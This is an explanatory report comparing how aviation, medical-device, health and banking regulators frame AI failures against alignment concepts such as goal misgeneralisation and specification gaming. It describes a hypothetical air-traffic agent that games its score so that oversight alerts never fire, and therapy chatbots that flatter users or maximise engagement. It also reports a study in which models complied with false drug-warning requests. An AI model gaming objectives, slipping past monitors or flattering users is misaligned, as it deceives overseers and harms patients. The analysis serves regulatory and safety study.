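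The proposed issue also covers large language models. According to the essay, EASA would allow developers to use off-the-shelf models under strict limits on criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could cause, and after careful evaluation of their performance. A criticality limit is useful when engineers cannot tell whether a model is misaligned or merely unreliable, because it limits the damage in both cases. EASA excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task, because no one can currently certify it.

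EASA's definition of AI now suits these systems better. In 2024 EASA defined AI as technology that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The proposed issue adopts the EU AI Act's definition, which allows a system's objectives to be explicit or implicit. An implicit objective could be one that nobody wrote down, which is closer to how alignment researchers think about a trained system's goal.

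EASA divides Level 3, advanced automation, into Level 3A, where a person supervises remotely and intervenes when the system raises an alert, and Level 3B, where no human takes part. For Level 3B, EASA proposes "delegated oversight", in which an independent "operational oversight system" does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. Both arrangements are meant to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

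A remote supervisor may have very little time. If two airliners fly towards each other, each at 450 knots, the distance between them shrinks by 15 nautical miles a minute. If the alert comes when they are 20 nautical miles apart, the supervisor has one minute before they are 5 nautical miles apart. If the alert depends on the agent's own score, it may not come at all, because an agent that games its objective can still score well.

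Delegated oversight has the same weakness if the overseer checks the wrong thing. An oversight system that counted losses of separation in separate 20-minute periods could miss that a conflict in one period began with a delay in the one before. A system that projected each aircraft's path and measured the distances between aircraft would catch the problem without any information about the agent's reward. To be independent, an overseer therefore needs a separate measure of safety as well as separate software.

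Under the proposed issue, a board at EASA could also reduce the assurance level required of a system by one step if the applicant shows a net safety benefit, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a fixed minimum. Developers could gather data in "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real flights. There is a good case for allowing the reduction, since refusing a safer system can also lead to deaths. But if applicants measure the benefit with the same score they used in training, a system that games the score could receive lighter scrutiny.

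EASA's terminology may partly explain why it has said little about goals. Its 2024 glossary reserves "autonomy" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside control, and uses "advanced automation" for systems that operate without human intervention under specified conditions. The distinction reassures people who fear that a machine will change its own goal, but goal misgeneralisation does not require such a change. The agent that ran past the coin kept the goal it had at the end of training, and its designers had misunderstood that goal.

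### The US roadmap

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out the agency's principles and plans, which do not bind manufacturers. Two of the principles are to avoid personifying AI and to distinguish "learned" from "learning" AI.

The first principle, as JDA Solutions' *FAA’s ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future* summarises it, is that engineers should treat AI as a tool and avoid human-centric language, so that everyone understands AI's role and limitations. The FAA's main concern is responsibility. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, it holds that "the system designer and AI developer, not the AI itself" are responsible for meeting a system's requirements. An accident report that blamed the traffic agent for "deciding" to delay a conflict would draw attention away from the people who ended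 every exercise after 20 minutes.

This advice is compatible with research on misalignment, since Shah and colleagues define a goal by what a system does and make no claim about its desires. But engineers who take the advice too literally could treat a learned system as an ordinary computer program and look for a bug in the code, when the traffic agent's code works exactly as its programmers intended. They still need to ask what task the agent's behaviour would serve well, and whether that is the task they wanted done.

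EASA is more willing to use human terms. It describes some Level 2 systems as team members that share goals with people, though it also worries about the effects. Its glossary defines "attachment" as a strong emotional bond between a user and an AI system, and slides on ICAO's website list human attachment as a subject of EASA's ethics assessment. Some manufacturers prefer the FAA's tone. Ryan reported that Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026, promotes its cockpit system, which compares options, with the assurance that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

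The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in its operating environment, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. This corresponds closely to EASA's distinction between offline and online learning. The FAA warns that adaptation can degrade performance and weaken a system's "original safety profile". The concern is sensible, but it assumes that the original profile was sound. The traffic agent would count as learned AI because it never changes after its developers freeze it, yet it would be unsafe from its first day in service.

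EASA has concentrated on general guidance before approving its first applications, whereas the FAA has preferred to learn from particular products. The FAA uses documents called issue papers to settle new technical questions with each applicant. An FAA engineer could therefore ask one company how it designed and tested a reward before any general rule on the subject existed, but the next applicant might not learn the answer.

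## The US Food and Drug Administration: bias as unequal accuracy, change as drift

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes many failures of AI in medical devices as bias or drift. It defines bias as systematic error, but mostly looks for devices that work less well for some patients, hospitals or equipment than for others. It uses drift to mean a change in the data a device receives. The FDA asks device makers for representative data and separate results for subgroups to address bias, and encourages them to monitor their devices and plan updates in advance to address drift. These measures can all miss a device that accurately predicts the wrong thing, which was the fault in the best-known case of racial bias in health software.

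### Draft guidance and binding rules

The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States, including software that meets the legal definition of a device. In January 2025 it set out its approach to AI in a draft guidance document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft is not binding, and the final version won't be either. The FDA uses "should" for recommendations, and device makers may choose another method that satisfies the law.

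The FDA put the final version of the draft guidance on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, then moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have published it.

FDA officials sometimes describe the draft's recommendations as if they were already rules. According to MedTech Dive, Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told a conference in April 2026 that developers are required to train AI on data that reflect the patients it is meant for, which the draft only recommends. The difference may not matter much to a company seeking approval, because FDA reviewers can ask for more information before they decide.

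Makers also have binding duties: they must run a quality system, report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, and get each device through a review. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The older device need not use AI, as long as the new one doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Makers of new types of device can use the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

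The FDA recognizes that AI researchers use some words differently than it does. It gives the example of "validation", which researchers often use for adjusting a model during development. In device law, validation means producing objective evidence that the finished product meets the requirements of its intended use, and the FDA asks manufacturers to use the word only in that sense.

### Two definitions of bias

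In the draft, the FDA defines AI bias as a potential tendency to produce "incorrect results in a systematic, but sometimes unforeseeable way". This is close to statistical bias. The definition appears twice. In the first, the errors may affect all of the intended patients or only a subset. In the second, they come from limitations in the training data or wrong assumptions in the learning process.

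The agency also has an AI glossary, which Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* dates to September 2024. It is an educational resource and does not count as FDA policy. There the FDA describes bias as a systematic deviation in predictions or outcomes for certain data points or groups "compared to others". The comparison is with other cases, whereas in the draft it is with the correct result. The two definitions can therefore give different answers about the same device. Suppose a tool measures tumours on scans:

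| The tool's measurements | Draft guidance | Glossary, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm too large for every patient | Biased | Not biased |
| 2 mm too large for one group only | Biased | Biased |
| Correct for everyone, but one group really has larger tumours | Not biased | Possibly biased |

The FDA surely doesn't want makers to correct accurate measurements, so the draft's definition is safer to use. It also covers more than unfair bias. The subsets it mentions include healthcare settings and input devices as well as age and sex, so a skin-cancer detector that fails on one brand of camera counts as biased, just like one that fails on dark skin.

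In one of the FDA's examples, every training photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler, so a model may learn to look for rulers. The FDA calls the ruler a confounder and treats the result as AI bias. Suppose a developer has 100 photographs of melanomas, all with rulers, and 900 of harmless moles, all without. A model that only detects rulers will classify all 1,000 correctly, but it will miss every melanoma in a clinic that doesn't use rulers. An alignment researcher would recognise this failure, which is similar to that of the agent that ran past its coin.

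In this case the choice of term matters little, because the developer would add photographs of melanomas without rulers either way. The FDA also notes that a test set with the same confounder can't reveal the problem. This is one reason it recommends that test data generally come from different clinical sites than the development data.

### Representative data and results by subgroup

In the draft, the FDA asks makers to explain how their data represent the patients a device is meant for, and to describe the demographics and disease severity of the patients in the data and the equipment and sites that produced it. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical testing. It is wary of relying heavily on foreign data, because patients and medical practice may differ from those in the United States. Makers should also keep the test data away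 from the people who develop the model.

They should then report results by subgroup. The FDA's subgroups generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site, equipment and sometimes the user's skill.

Unless a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the FDA doesn't expect the study to be large enough for a statistically firm result in each subgroup. It asks only for "reasonable numbers of patients". This is a practical compromise, but results from small subgroups can be very imprecise. If a device detects 18 of 20 tumours in one group, its measured detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 of 200, the interval would be about 85% to 94%. Subgroup results may therefore look reassuring even when the subgroups were too small to reveal a serious gap in accuracy.

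The recommendations on subgroup analysis don't set a maximum gap either. The FDA says poor results in a group could make a device unsafe for that group and so affect the scope of its intended use. For example, if a detector works badly on children, its maker could offer it for adults only. That would protect children from a bad device, but the inequality would remain because only adults would have one that works well.

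Accuracy also depends on the clinician using the device. The FDA recommends testing the "human-AI team" when a person makes the final decision. For imaging tools, this usually means a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. Such a study could show, for example, that doctors wrongly overrule the device more often for one group of patients, which a test of the software alone would miss.

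### What makers publish

Patients and doctors generally can't see the full evidence that makers give the FDA, but they can read the public summaries of authorised devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the summaries of 903 devices and found clinical performance studies reported for 505 (56%). Of those 505, 145 (29%) had data by sex and 117 (23%) addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

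Information on race is even scarcer. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the people studied. A summary that gives the racial make-up of a study may still not report whether the device worked equally well for everyone.

The FDA may have seen results that a company did not publish, so a gap in a summary does not prove that the company never did the analysis. In both reviews, most devices also predate the 2025 draft. But a hospital usually can't tell from the public record whether a detector will work for its patients. The draft would help if makers followed it. In it, the FDA recommends that summaries describe the demographics of the training data, the test data and the intended patients, and suggests a standard "model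 card" for the main facts.

### Drift and generalisability

The FDA sometimes uses "data drift" in the usual research sense of change over time, for example when the systems that supply a device's inputs change in ways its users may not notice. But it also uses the term for any difference between the data used to develop a device and the data the device receives in use. Under that wider meaning, a device can have data drift on its first day in a new hospital, before anything has changed.

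The FDA's glossary has the same ambiguity. It first defines data drift as change over time, but its examples include differences in medical practice between where developers trained a model and where clinicians use it. A manufacturer who read only the definition might monitor for change over time but not check whether each new hospital resembled those where the model was trained.

The FDA's draft uses "generalisability" for whether a model works across the intended patients, and for whether a study's results apply to other populations and clinical sites, but neither its main text nor the FDA's glossary defines the word. EASA's "generalisation capability" covers only data like the training data, so a model could meet EASA's definition and still fail to generalise in the FDA's sense, for example at a hospital with different patients and scanners. The FDA's glossary defines robustness as maintaining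 performance in circumstances such as noisy data, unseen data, drift or an attack.

The glossary has no entry for extrapolation. The FDA largely uses "intended use" instead, which covers the patients a device is for, the setting and the compatible equipment. This works somewhat like an operational design domain, but the limits are weaker than those of the European aircraft-spacing tool, which switches to its fallback automatically. The FDA asks makers to describe any quality checks on a device's inputs, but it often has to rely on clinicians to read the label and notice when a patient falls outside the intended use.

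Monitoring can catch some of what testing missed. Suppose a tool detects 90% of tumours until a hospital replaces half its scanners. If it detects only 70% on the new ones, its overall rate falls to 80%. In a month with 20 tumours, it would miss four instead of two, and the hospital may not find out until the patients return with symptoms. The FDA makes the related point that when a device predicts a patient's future, the professional who sees the outcome may not be the one who used the prediction. A monitor that checks the inputs would show on the first day that half the scans came from unfamiliar machines. It couldn't show whether accuracy had fallen, so the maker would still need to compare the tool's results with later diagnoses.

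The FDA recommends monitoring both a device's performance and possible causes of change, including shifts in patient demographics, disease prevalence, input data and users' behaviour. It generally doesn't require makers to submit a monitoring plan for 510(k) devices, but it may require one for a new type of device through the De Novo process or as a condition of premarket approval. Since most AI devices use the 510(k) process, most makers can choose whether to submit a plan, although they still have to report serious incidents.

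An attacker can also cause bias or drift. The FDA's examples include tampering with training data to create biased behaviour and slowly shifting a device's inputs until its accuracy falls. Unlike the US Department of Energy's categories, the FDA's terms describe what happens to the device, regardless of who caused it.

### Approving changes in advance

A fixed model will gradually go out of date if medical data keep changing. The maker can retrain it, but a significant change to a device can require a new application to the FDA, so the maker might leave an outdated model in use because updating it would take too long. The predetermined change control plan is meant to prevent this. The maker describes future updates and how it will test them in its original application, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can later release updates that follow the plan without applying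 again.

Congress gave predetermined change control plans a legal basis in 2022. The FDA published draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. According to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, the final version covered AI more broadly instead of focusing on machine learning, and added a section on tracking device versions. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes it as largely consistent with the draft. In August 2025, the FDA issued another final version, which covers the contents of a plan, its review and the changes that still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

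A plan lists the intended changes, describes how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance is non-binding, but an authorised plan has legal consequences. A change to a device with premarket approval normally needs a supplementary application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker can skip the application if the change is consistent with the plan and the device remains safe and effective.

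Suppose the maker of a tumour detector has a plan that allows retraining on scans from new machines. Each update must detect at least 90% of tumours overall and 87% in every listed patient group, and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans.

| Proposed update | Tumours detected | Lowest group | False alarms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add scans from a new machine | 92% | 89% | 9% | The maker can release it |
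| Add many scans from the new machine at one large hospital | 94% | 81% | 8% | The maker must not release it |
| Extend the detector from adults to children | 91% | 88% | 9% | The maker must apply to the FDA, because the plan doesn't cover children |

The second update has the best average and would have passed under a plan without limits for each group. Change control can therefore also protect against unfair bias, but only if the maker and the FDA identify the right groups beforehand. The tests also have to stay independent, because a maker that tries many versions on the same test set may eventually get one through by luck.

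Aviation regulators have been more cautious. EASA's 2024 guidance excluded systems that keep learning in service. The FDA invites makers of models that update automatically or continuously to discuss them early in development, and refers them to its guidance on change control plans. The two approaches may be closer in practice than they sound, because an update under a plan still has to pass tests that the FDA reviewed in advance. Other countries may adopt similar plans. An international forum of device regulators finalised principles for them in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

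A change control plan assumes that the model's target was chosen correctly. The maker retrains the model and checks whether it still predicts that target well. If the target was a poor choice, each update can pass every test and make the model more accurate at predicting it, without correcting the original mistake.

### A program that predicted the wrong thing

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied such a mistake in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Many US health systems and insurers used a commercial program to find patients with complex needs, who could then get extra help such as more attention from nurses. The program scored each patient's risk from insurance records, without using race as an input.

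The score predicted how much the patient's medical care would cost in the following year. Cost partly reflects how sick patients are, because sick people need more care, but it also depends on how easily they can get care and how doctors treat them. In the study's data, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

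The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score were automatically identified for the programme of extra help. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients also had more severe illness than White patients with the same score on several measures drawn from laboratory results and blood pressure. The researchers estimated that removing the gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

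Yet the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. For example, suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of care a year for a White patient but only $2,000 for a Black patient, and the program predicts both amounts perfectly. Anyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000 gets extra help.

| Chronic illnesses | Predicted cost, White patient | Predicted cost, Black patient | Who gets help? |
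|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10,000 | $8,000 | Neither |
| 5 | $12,500 | $10,000 | White patient only |
| 6 | $15,000 | $12,000 | Both |

Every prediction in the table is correct, so the program has no statistical bias as a predictor of cost. But it is wrong in a consistent direction for Black patients when used as a measure of need.

### Bias or a badly chosen objective?

Health policy experts usually call this case bias, and rightly, because the program gave Black patients less help than equally sick White patients, which is unfair bias on almost any definition. An alignment researcher would say that its designers chose the wrong objective. They wanted to find the patients who most needed help, but built a program to find the patients who would cost the most. The case has the same underlying fault as the robot arm that flipped its block, though it is not a very clear case of specification gaming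 because the program didn't discover a loophole.

Both descriptions are accurate, but they can lead to different repairs. A team that hears "bias" may suspect data bias and collect more records from Black patients, but this would change nothing in the example above, where the predictions are already perfect. The team may instead compare the program's accuracy between groups, as the FDA recommends. If the team measures how accurately the program predicts cost, it will find no gap and may declare the program fair. The team could also lower the threshold for Black patients to $10,000. That would help the patient with five illnesses, but the program would still rank patients by cost and overlook other sick people whose care costs little because, for example, they live far from a hospital.

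A team told that its program has the "wrong objective" will ask what the program should predict instead. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this repair by training models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The researchers then worked with the program's maker on a national data set of about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. A new score that combined predictions of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

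The objective is therefore the better guide to the repair but a poorer guide to finding the problem. A team worried only about objectives might have seen that high-scoring patients were sicker on average and stopped there. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they separated patients by race and used a measure of health independent of the program's target. The new objective needs the same check, because the number of recorded illnesses also depends on access to doctors. If doctors diagnose fewer of the illnesses that Black patients have, a model trained on diagnoses will still underestimate their needs.

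The FDA might never have reviewed this program, because it selected patients for extra support and did not diagnose or treat a disease. The boundary of what the agency reviews has moved since then, and the agency revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that whether software falls under FDA review can depend on details such as whether it analyses a medical image.

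For software that does count as a device, the draft guidance has a rule that could catch a badly chosen target. Its chapter on data management says that the "reference standard", meaning the best available truth about each patient, "should reflect the clinical task". Next year's medical bill would be a poor reference standard for a program meant to find the sickest patients. For devices that measure something hard to define, the FDA suggests evidence of "construct validity", meaning that a test measures what its makers propose to measure. It also asks makers to describe any loss function they used, which is the score that training is meant to reduce. A reviewer could then see that a model had learned to predict costs.

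These recommendations address the objective more directly than the FDA's definition of AI bias does, though on a generous reading "cost equals need" could count as a wrong assumption in the learning process. They also depend on how the maker describes the device's purpose. A reviewer can object that cost is the wrong standard if the maker says the program identifies patients who need help, but not if the maker says it forecasts spending. In that case cost is the right standard, and the mistake happens later, when a hospital uses the forecast to decide who gets a nurse.

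## Health regulators and generative AI

Health regulators mostly describe the failures of generative AI in terms from medicine and product safety, such as hallucination, overreliance and missed crises. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, so a chatbot that gives health advice, unlike a tool that measures a tumour, has no single reading to compare with the truth. The FDA's device guidance concentrates on bias and drift. In November 2025, the agency held a public meeting on AI therapists. The word "misalignment" appears in neither the meeting's briefing nor its minutes, though AI researchers would use it for some of the hazards that speakers raised.

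### The FDA's advisory committee

The Digital Health Advisory Committee gives the FDA nonbinding advice. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. It then asked what would change if the maker sold the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose depression by itself, extended it to several conditions or offered it to children. Craven (2025) reported in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that some members seemed shocked by the questions.

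Committee members thought the prescribed chatbot could shorten waits and reach more patients. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they also saw substantial risks, including missed signs of harm, hallucinatory advice, drift, bias magnified at scale, and overuse or dependence. They considered the non-prescription versions much riskier. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds the risk of unhealthy parasocial relationships, one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot that the user treats as a person.

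The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) borrows a definition of hallucination from the US standards institute NIST. A system hallucinates when it confidently presents false content "to meet the programmed objective of fulfilling a user's prompt". This is close to specification gaming, because the false answer serves the objective. But developers don't program that objective into a language model directly. They train the model to predict text and then usually to give answers that score well, often with human raters. If raters prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", the model may learn to guess confidently, which is specification gaming. If it learned a wrong dose from its training data, it is mistaken but not gaming the objective. Developers would need to change the scoring to stop the guessing and correct the data to fix the dose.

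The FDA's briefing also defines AI as a system with "human-defined objectives". EASA has proposed replacing the same wording with a definition that allows for implicit objectives.

Two outside speakers raised sycophancy, the research term for flattery of the user. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, described it as models agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, and Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily warned about it in consumer chatbots. Other speakers presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and assist with self-harm. The committee did not include sycophancy in its own list of risks.

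Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth said his team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts, and the models gave unsafe or ineffective replies. The FDA generally addresses bias by asking for representative data, but that would not solve this problem, because real transcripts can represent therapy accurately and still contain replies that a chatbot should not imitate. The team then had experts write training examples based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In a randomised trial, people who used the resulting chatbot, Therabot, had strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

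The committee's proposed safeguards included a medical evaluation before prescription, a one-tap button for urgent help, and labels warning against overuse. Members also wanted trials to measure how often a device misses a safety event. One member, Tom Maddox, argued that reminding patients they are talking to a machine can't overcome automation bias. He thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do.

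### What the FDA did next

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions by the count in Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). The FDA's web page for the paper states that it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. Many in the industry had expected draft guidance, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments.

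According to Covington, the FDA is considering a risk rating based on what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and on the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Such a rating would work well for errors like a wrong dose but less well for flattery. If a chatbot agrees every evening that a depressed patient is too tired to see her friends, she may have stopped going out after two months, even though each reply could be reasonable on its own.

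The FDA is also considering a "competency" assessment modelled on the training of doctors, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported the FDA's concern that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs for traditional testing. An examination is a sensible way to sample such a large range. But a model could pass and still give in when a patient insists on a wrong answer, so the examination would have to include such patients.

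MedTech Dive reported that no generative AI device had reached the US market under FDA regulation. The law firm Steptoe disagrees in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, and attributes the clearance to a design that kept the language model away from decisions. The consultancy Innolitics describes another product, Limbic's Unpacked, in *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026). Unpacked checks each patient's message before it reaches the model and each draft reply before the patient hears it, and it sends safety alerts to a supervising clinician. Such checks can stop a harmful reply whether it flatters the patient or contains factual errors.

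Many people use chatbots that the FDA has never reviewed. The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that many developers market their products as wellness or companionship tools to avoid regulation as medical devices. Some states have acted on their own. Steptoe notes that Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025 and Rhode Island followed in June 2026.

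### The UK's AI Airlock

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has studied generative AI by working with developers in a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. The pilot involved four companies, according to the MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025). One of them, Automedica, had developed a language-model tool that gives clinicians guidelines during appointments. The MHRA examined how greater transparency and explainability could make such models safer, and how developers could reduce errors. It also held a workshop on hallucination.

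The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven technologies, including AI for clinical note-taking, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*. The report found that generative AI devices without guardrails start to do things beyond their original purpose. For example, a note-taking tool might begin to suggest diagnoses. The MHRA treats this as a failure to stay within the device's intended purpose, and the FDA's committee had a similar worry about "scope creep".

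The unwanted diagnosis would count as misalignment under the International AI Safety Report's wide definition, because it conflicts with the developer's intentions. It probably would not under Paul Christiano's narrower definition, since the tool may be trying to help the clinician. It also resembles extrapolation, because nobody has tested the tool's diagnoses. The developer can block diagnoses whichever description is right, so the MHRA can recommend a guardrail without choosing one.

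The MHRA also found that companies should tie the limits in their change control plans to clinical effects. For a note-taking tool, a limit on the number of drug allergies missing from its notes would be more useful than a general score for writing quality.

None of this is binding yet. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* page says the reports are not formal guidance, but their findings informed the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up to advise it on regulatory reform.

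### The World Health Organization

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance is part of the series *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* and contains more than 40 non-binding recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers.

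The WHO lists risks to patients who use the models directly, including false or incomplete statements, manipulation and loss of privacy. It also warns about automation bias, including a tendency to leave difficult choices to a model. The list has no heading for misalignment. Manipulation comes closest, but a chatbot that persuades a patient to buy a useless supplement may be doing what its developer wanted.

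The WHO recommends that independent auditors assess widely used models after release and publish the results by user group. Auditors could then find harms that appear only after months of conversation, which a short test before release would miss.

### Which hazards count as misalignment

| Hazard | Who raised it | Would alignment researchers call it misalignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers | FDA, MHRA, WHO | If training rewarded bluffing, but not if the model lacked the facts |
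| Flattery | Outside speakers at the FDA's meeting | Usually, if the model could have given an accurate answer |
| Over-reliance | FDA's committee, WHO | Not by itself, because it is the user's behaviour |
| Missed crises | FDA and its committee | Usually not, because the system failed to recognise the danger |
| Work beyond the intended purpose | FDA's committee, MHRA | Under the wide definition |

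A company that rewards over-reliance can turn it into misalignment. Suppose a developer tests two therapy chatbots on similar groups of patients, each with an average score of 16 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire. The first chatbot agrees with everything. Patients use it for 40 minutes a day, and their average score falls to 15. The second sets exercises and then ends the session. Patients use it for 15 minutes a day, and their average score falls to 10. If the developer selects for time spent, it will keep the first chatbot, even though that chatbot barely treats depression.

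Bradley Karlin of the US health research agency ARPA-H told the FDA's committee that insurers were similarly concerned about engagement without clinical value. The committee recommended that makers monitor both engagement and symptoms. Monitoring both would reveal the problem with the first chatbot, even if nobody called it misaligned.

A chatbot may also mishandle a suicidal message for more than one reason. It may not recognise the message, in which case its developers need a better detector. Or it may recognise the message but keep the patient talking because training rewarded long sessions, in which case a better detector won't help. Testers could distinguish the two cases by asking the same model to classify the message outside the conversation.

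### An experiment with false drug warnings

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to study flattery in medical advice. They first confirmed that five language models could match drugs' brand names to their generic names. They then gave each model 50 requests that made no sense. One was for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because of Tylenol's supposed new side effects, although these are the same drug.

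OpenAI's three GPT models complied with every request. One of Meta's two Llama models had the lowest compliance rate, at 42%. The researchers then told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the relevant facts first. With both changes, the best GPT models refused and gave the correct reason in 94% of cases. Extra training on examples of good refusals raised the rejection rate to 99–100% in the two models that received it and had little effect on their general and medical test results.

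The models had already matched the drug names correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these failures. A test of medical knowledge would therefore have missed the problem. Measuring hallucination rates, as the FDA's committee recommended in 2024, might also miss it if testers used only neutral questions. Testers also need to ask questions that contain false assumptions.

The researchers call the behaviour sycophancy, though it may be closer to obedience, since the user asked for a note and expressed no opinion. It is misalignment if the developers wanted the model to put accuracy before compliance. All five models are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

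### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing controls that loosen as an AI system gains experience. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The state's permission for this trial does not mean that the FDA has authorised the AI as a medical device.

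| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The FDA's committee had also favoured stepwise evaluation that begins with clinician oversight. In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, whereas later reviews can only detect one afterwards. The AI may choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm from any mistake, including one it makes to please a patient who wants something stronger.

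The early stages can reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 without an error, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. A weekly sample adds less protection against a single serious mistake. If the AI issued 200 prescriptions in a week, one of them with a serious mistake, and the physician checked 20 at random, she would have a 10% chance of checking that prescription.

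These figures also depend on the AI staying the same. If Nolla Health replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the earlier reviews would apply to a system no longer in use, and the physician would have good reason to go back to approving every prescription.

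## Bank supervisors: AI errors as model risk

Bank supervisors in the United States and Britain treat faulty AI predictions as model risk, their term for loss caused by wrong or misused models. The category predates most of the AI it now covers, as banks have long used statistical models to approve loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. Supervisors expect banks to check these models, and the checks suit extrapolation and statistical bias fairly well. Unfair bias in lending mostly falls under discrimination law. Misalignment is harder to address because a model can accurately predict a target that the bank was wrong to choose.

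### Error, misuse and three checks

The US approach dates from April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. It gives two main sources of model risk.

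One source of model risk is error. A bank may choose the wrong theory, use poor data or make a programming mistake, so that the outputs are inaccurate "when viewed against the design objective and intended business uses". The other is misuse. A sound mortgage model can still cause losses if a manager applies it to car loans.

Validators, who should generally not be the people who built or use the model, then make three checks. They assess its conceptual soundness by examining the design, data, assumptions and choice of variables, and by comparing the model with alternatives. They continually monitor whether the model still suits the bank's products, customers and markets. They also study overrides, the cases in which staff ignored or changed the model's output, since frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision.

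The third check, outcomes analysis, compares forecasts with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans will default within a year. If defaults were independent, chance alone would keep the number between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years, so a result of 260 would suggest that the model underestimates defaults. But a factory closure can ruin many borrowers at once, so the true range is wider. The agencies acknowledged that such tests don't always give clear answers. They wanted banks to investigate whether a large error came from an omitted factor, a wrong assumption (such as a straight-line relationship) or chance.

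### The 2026 replacement

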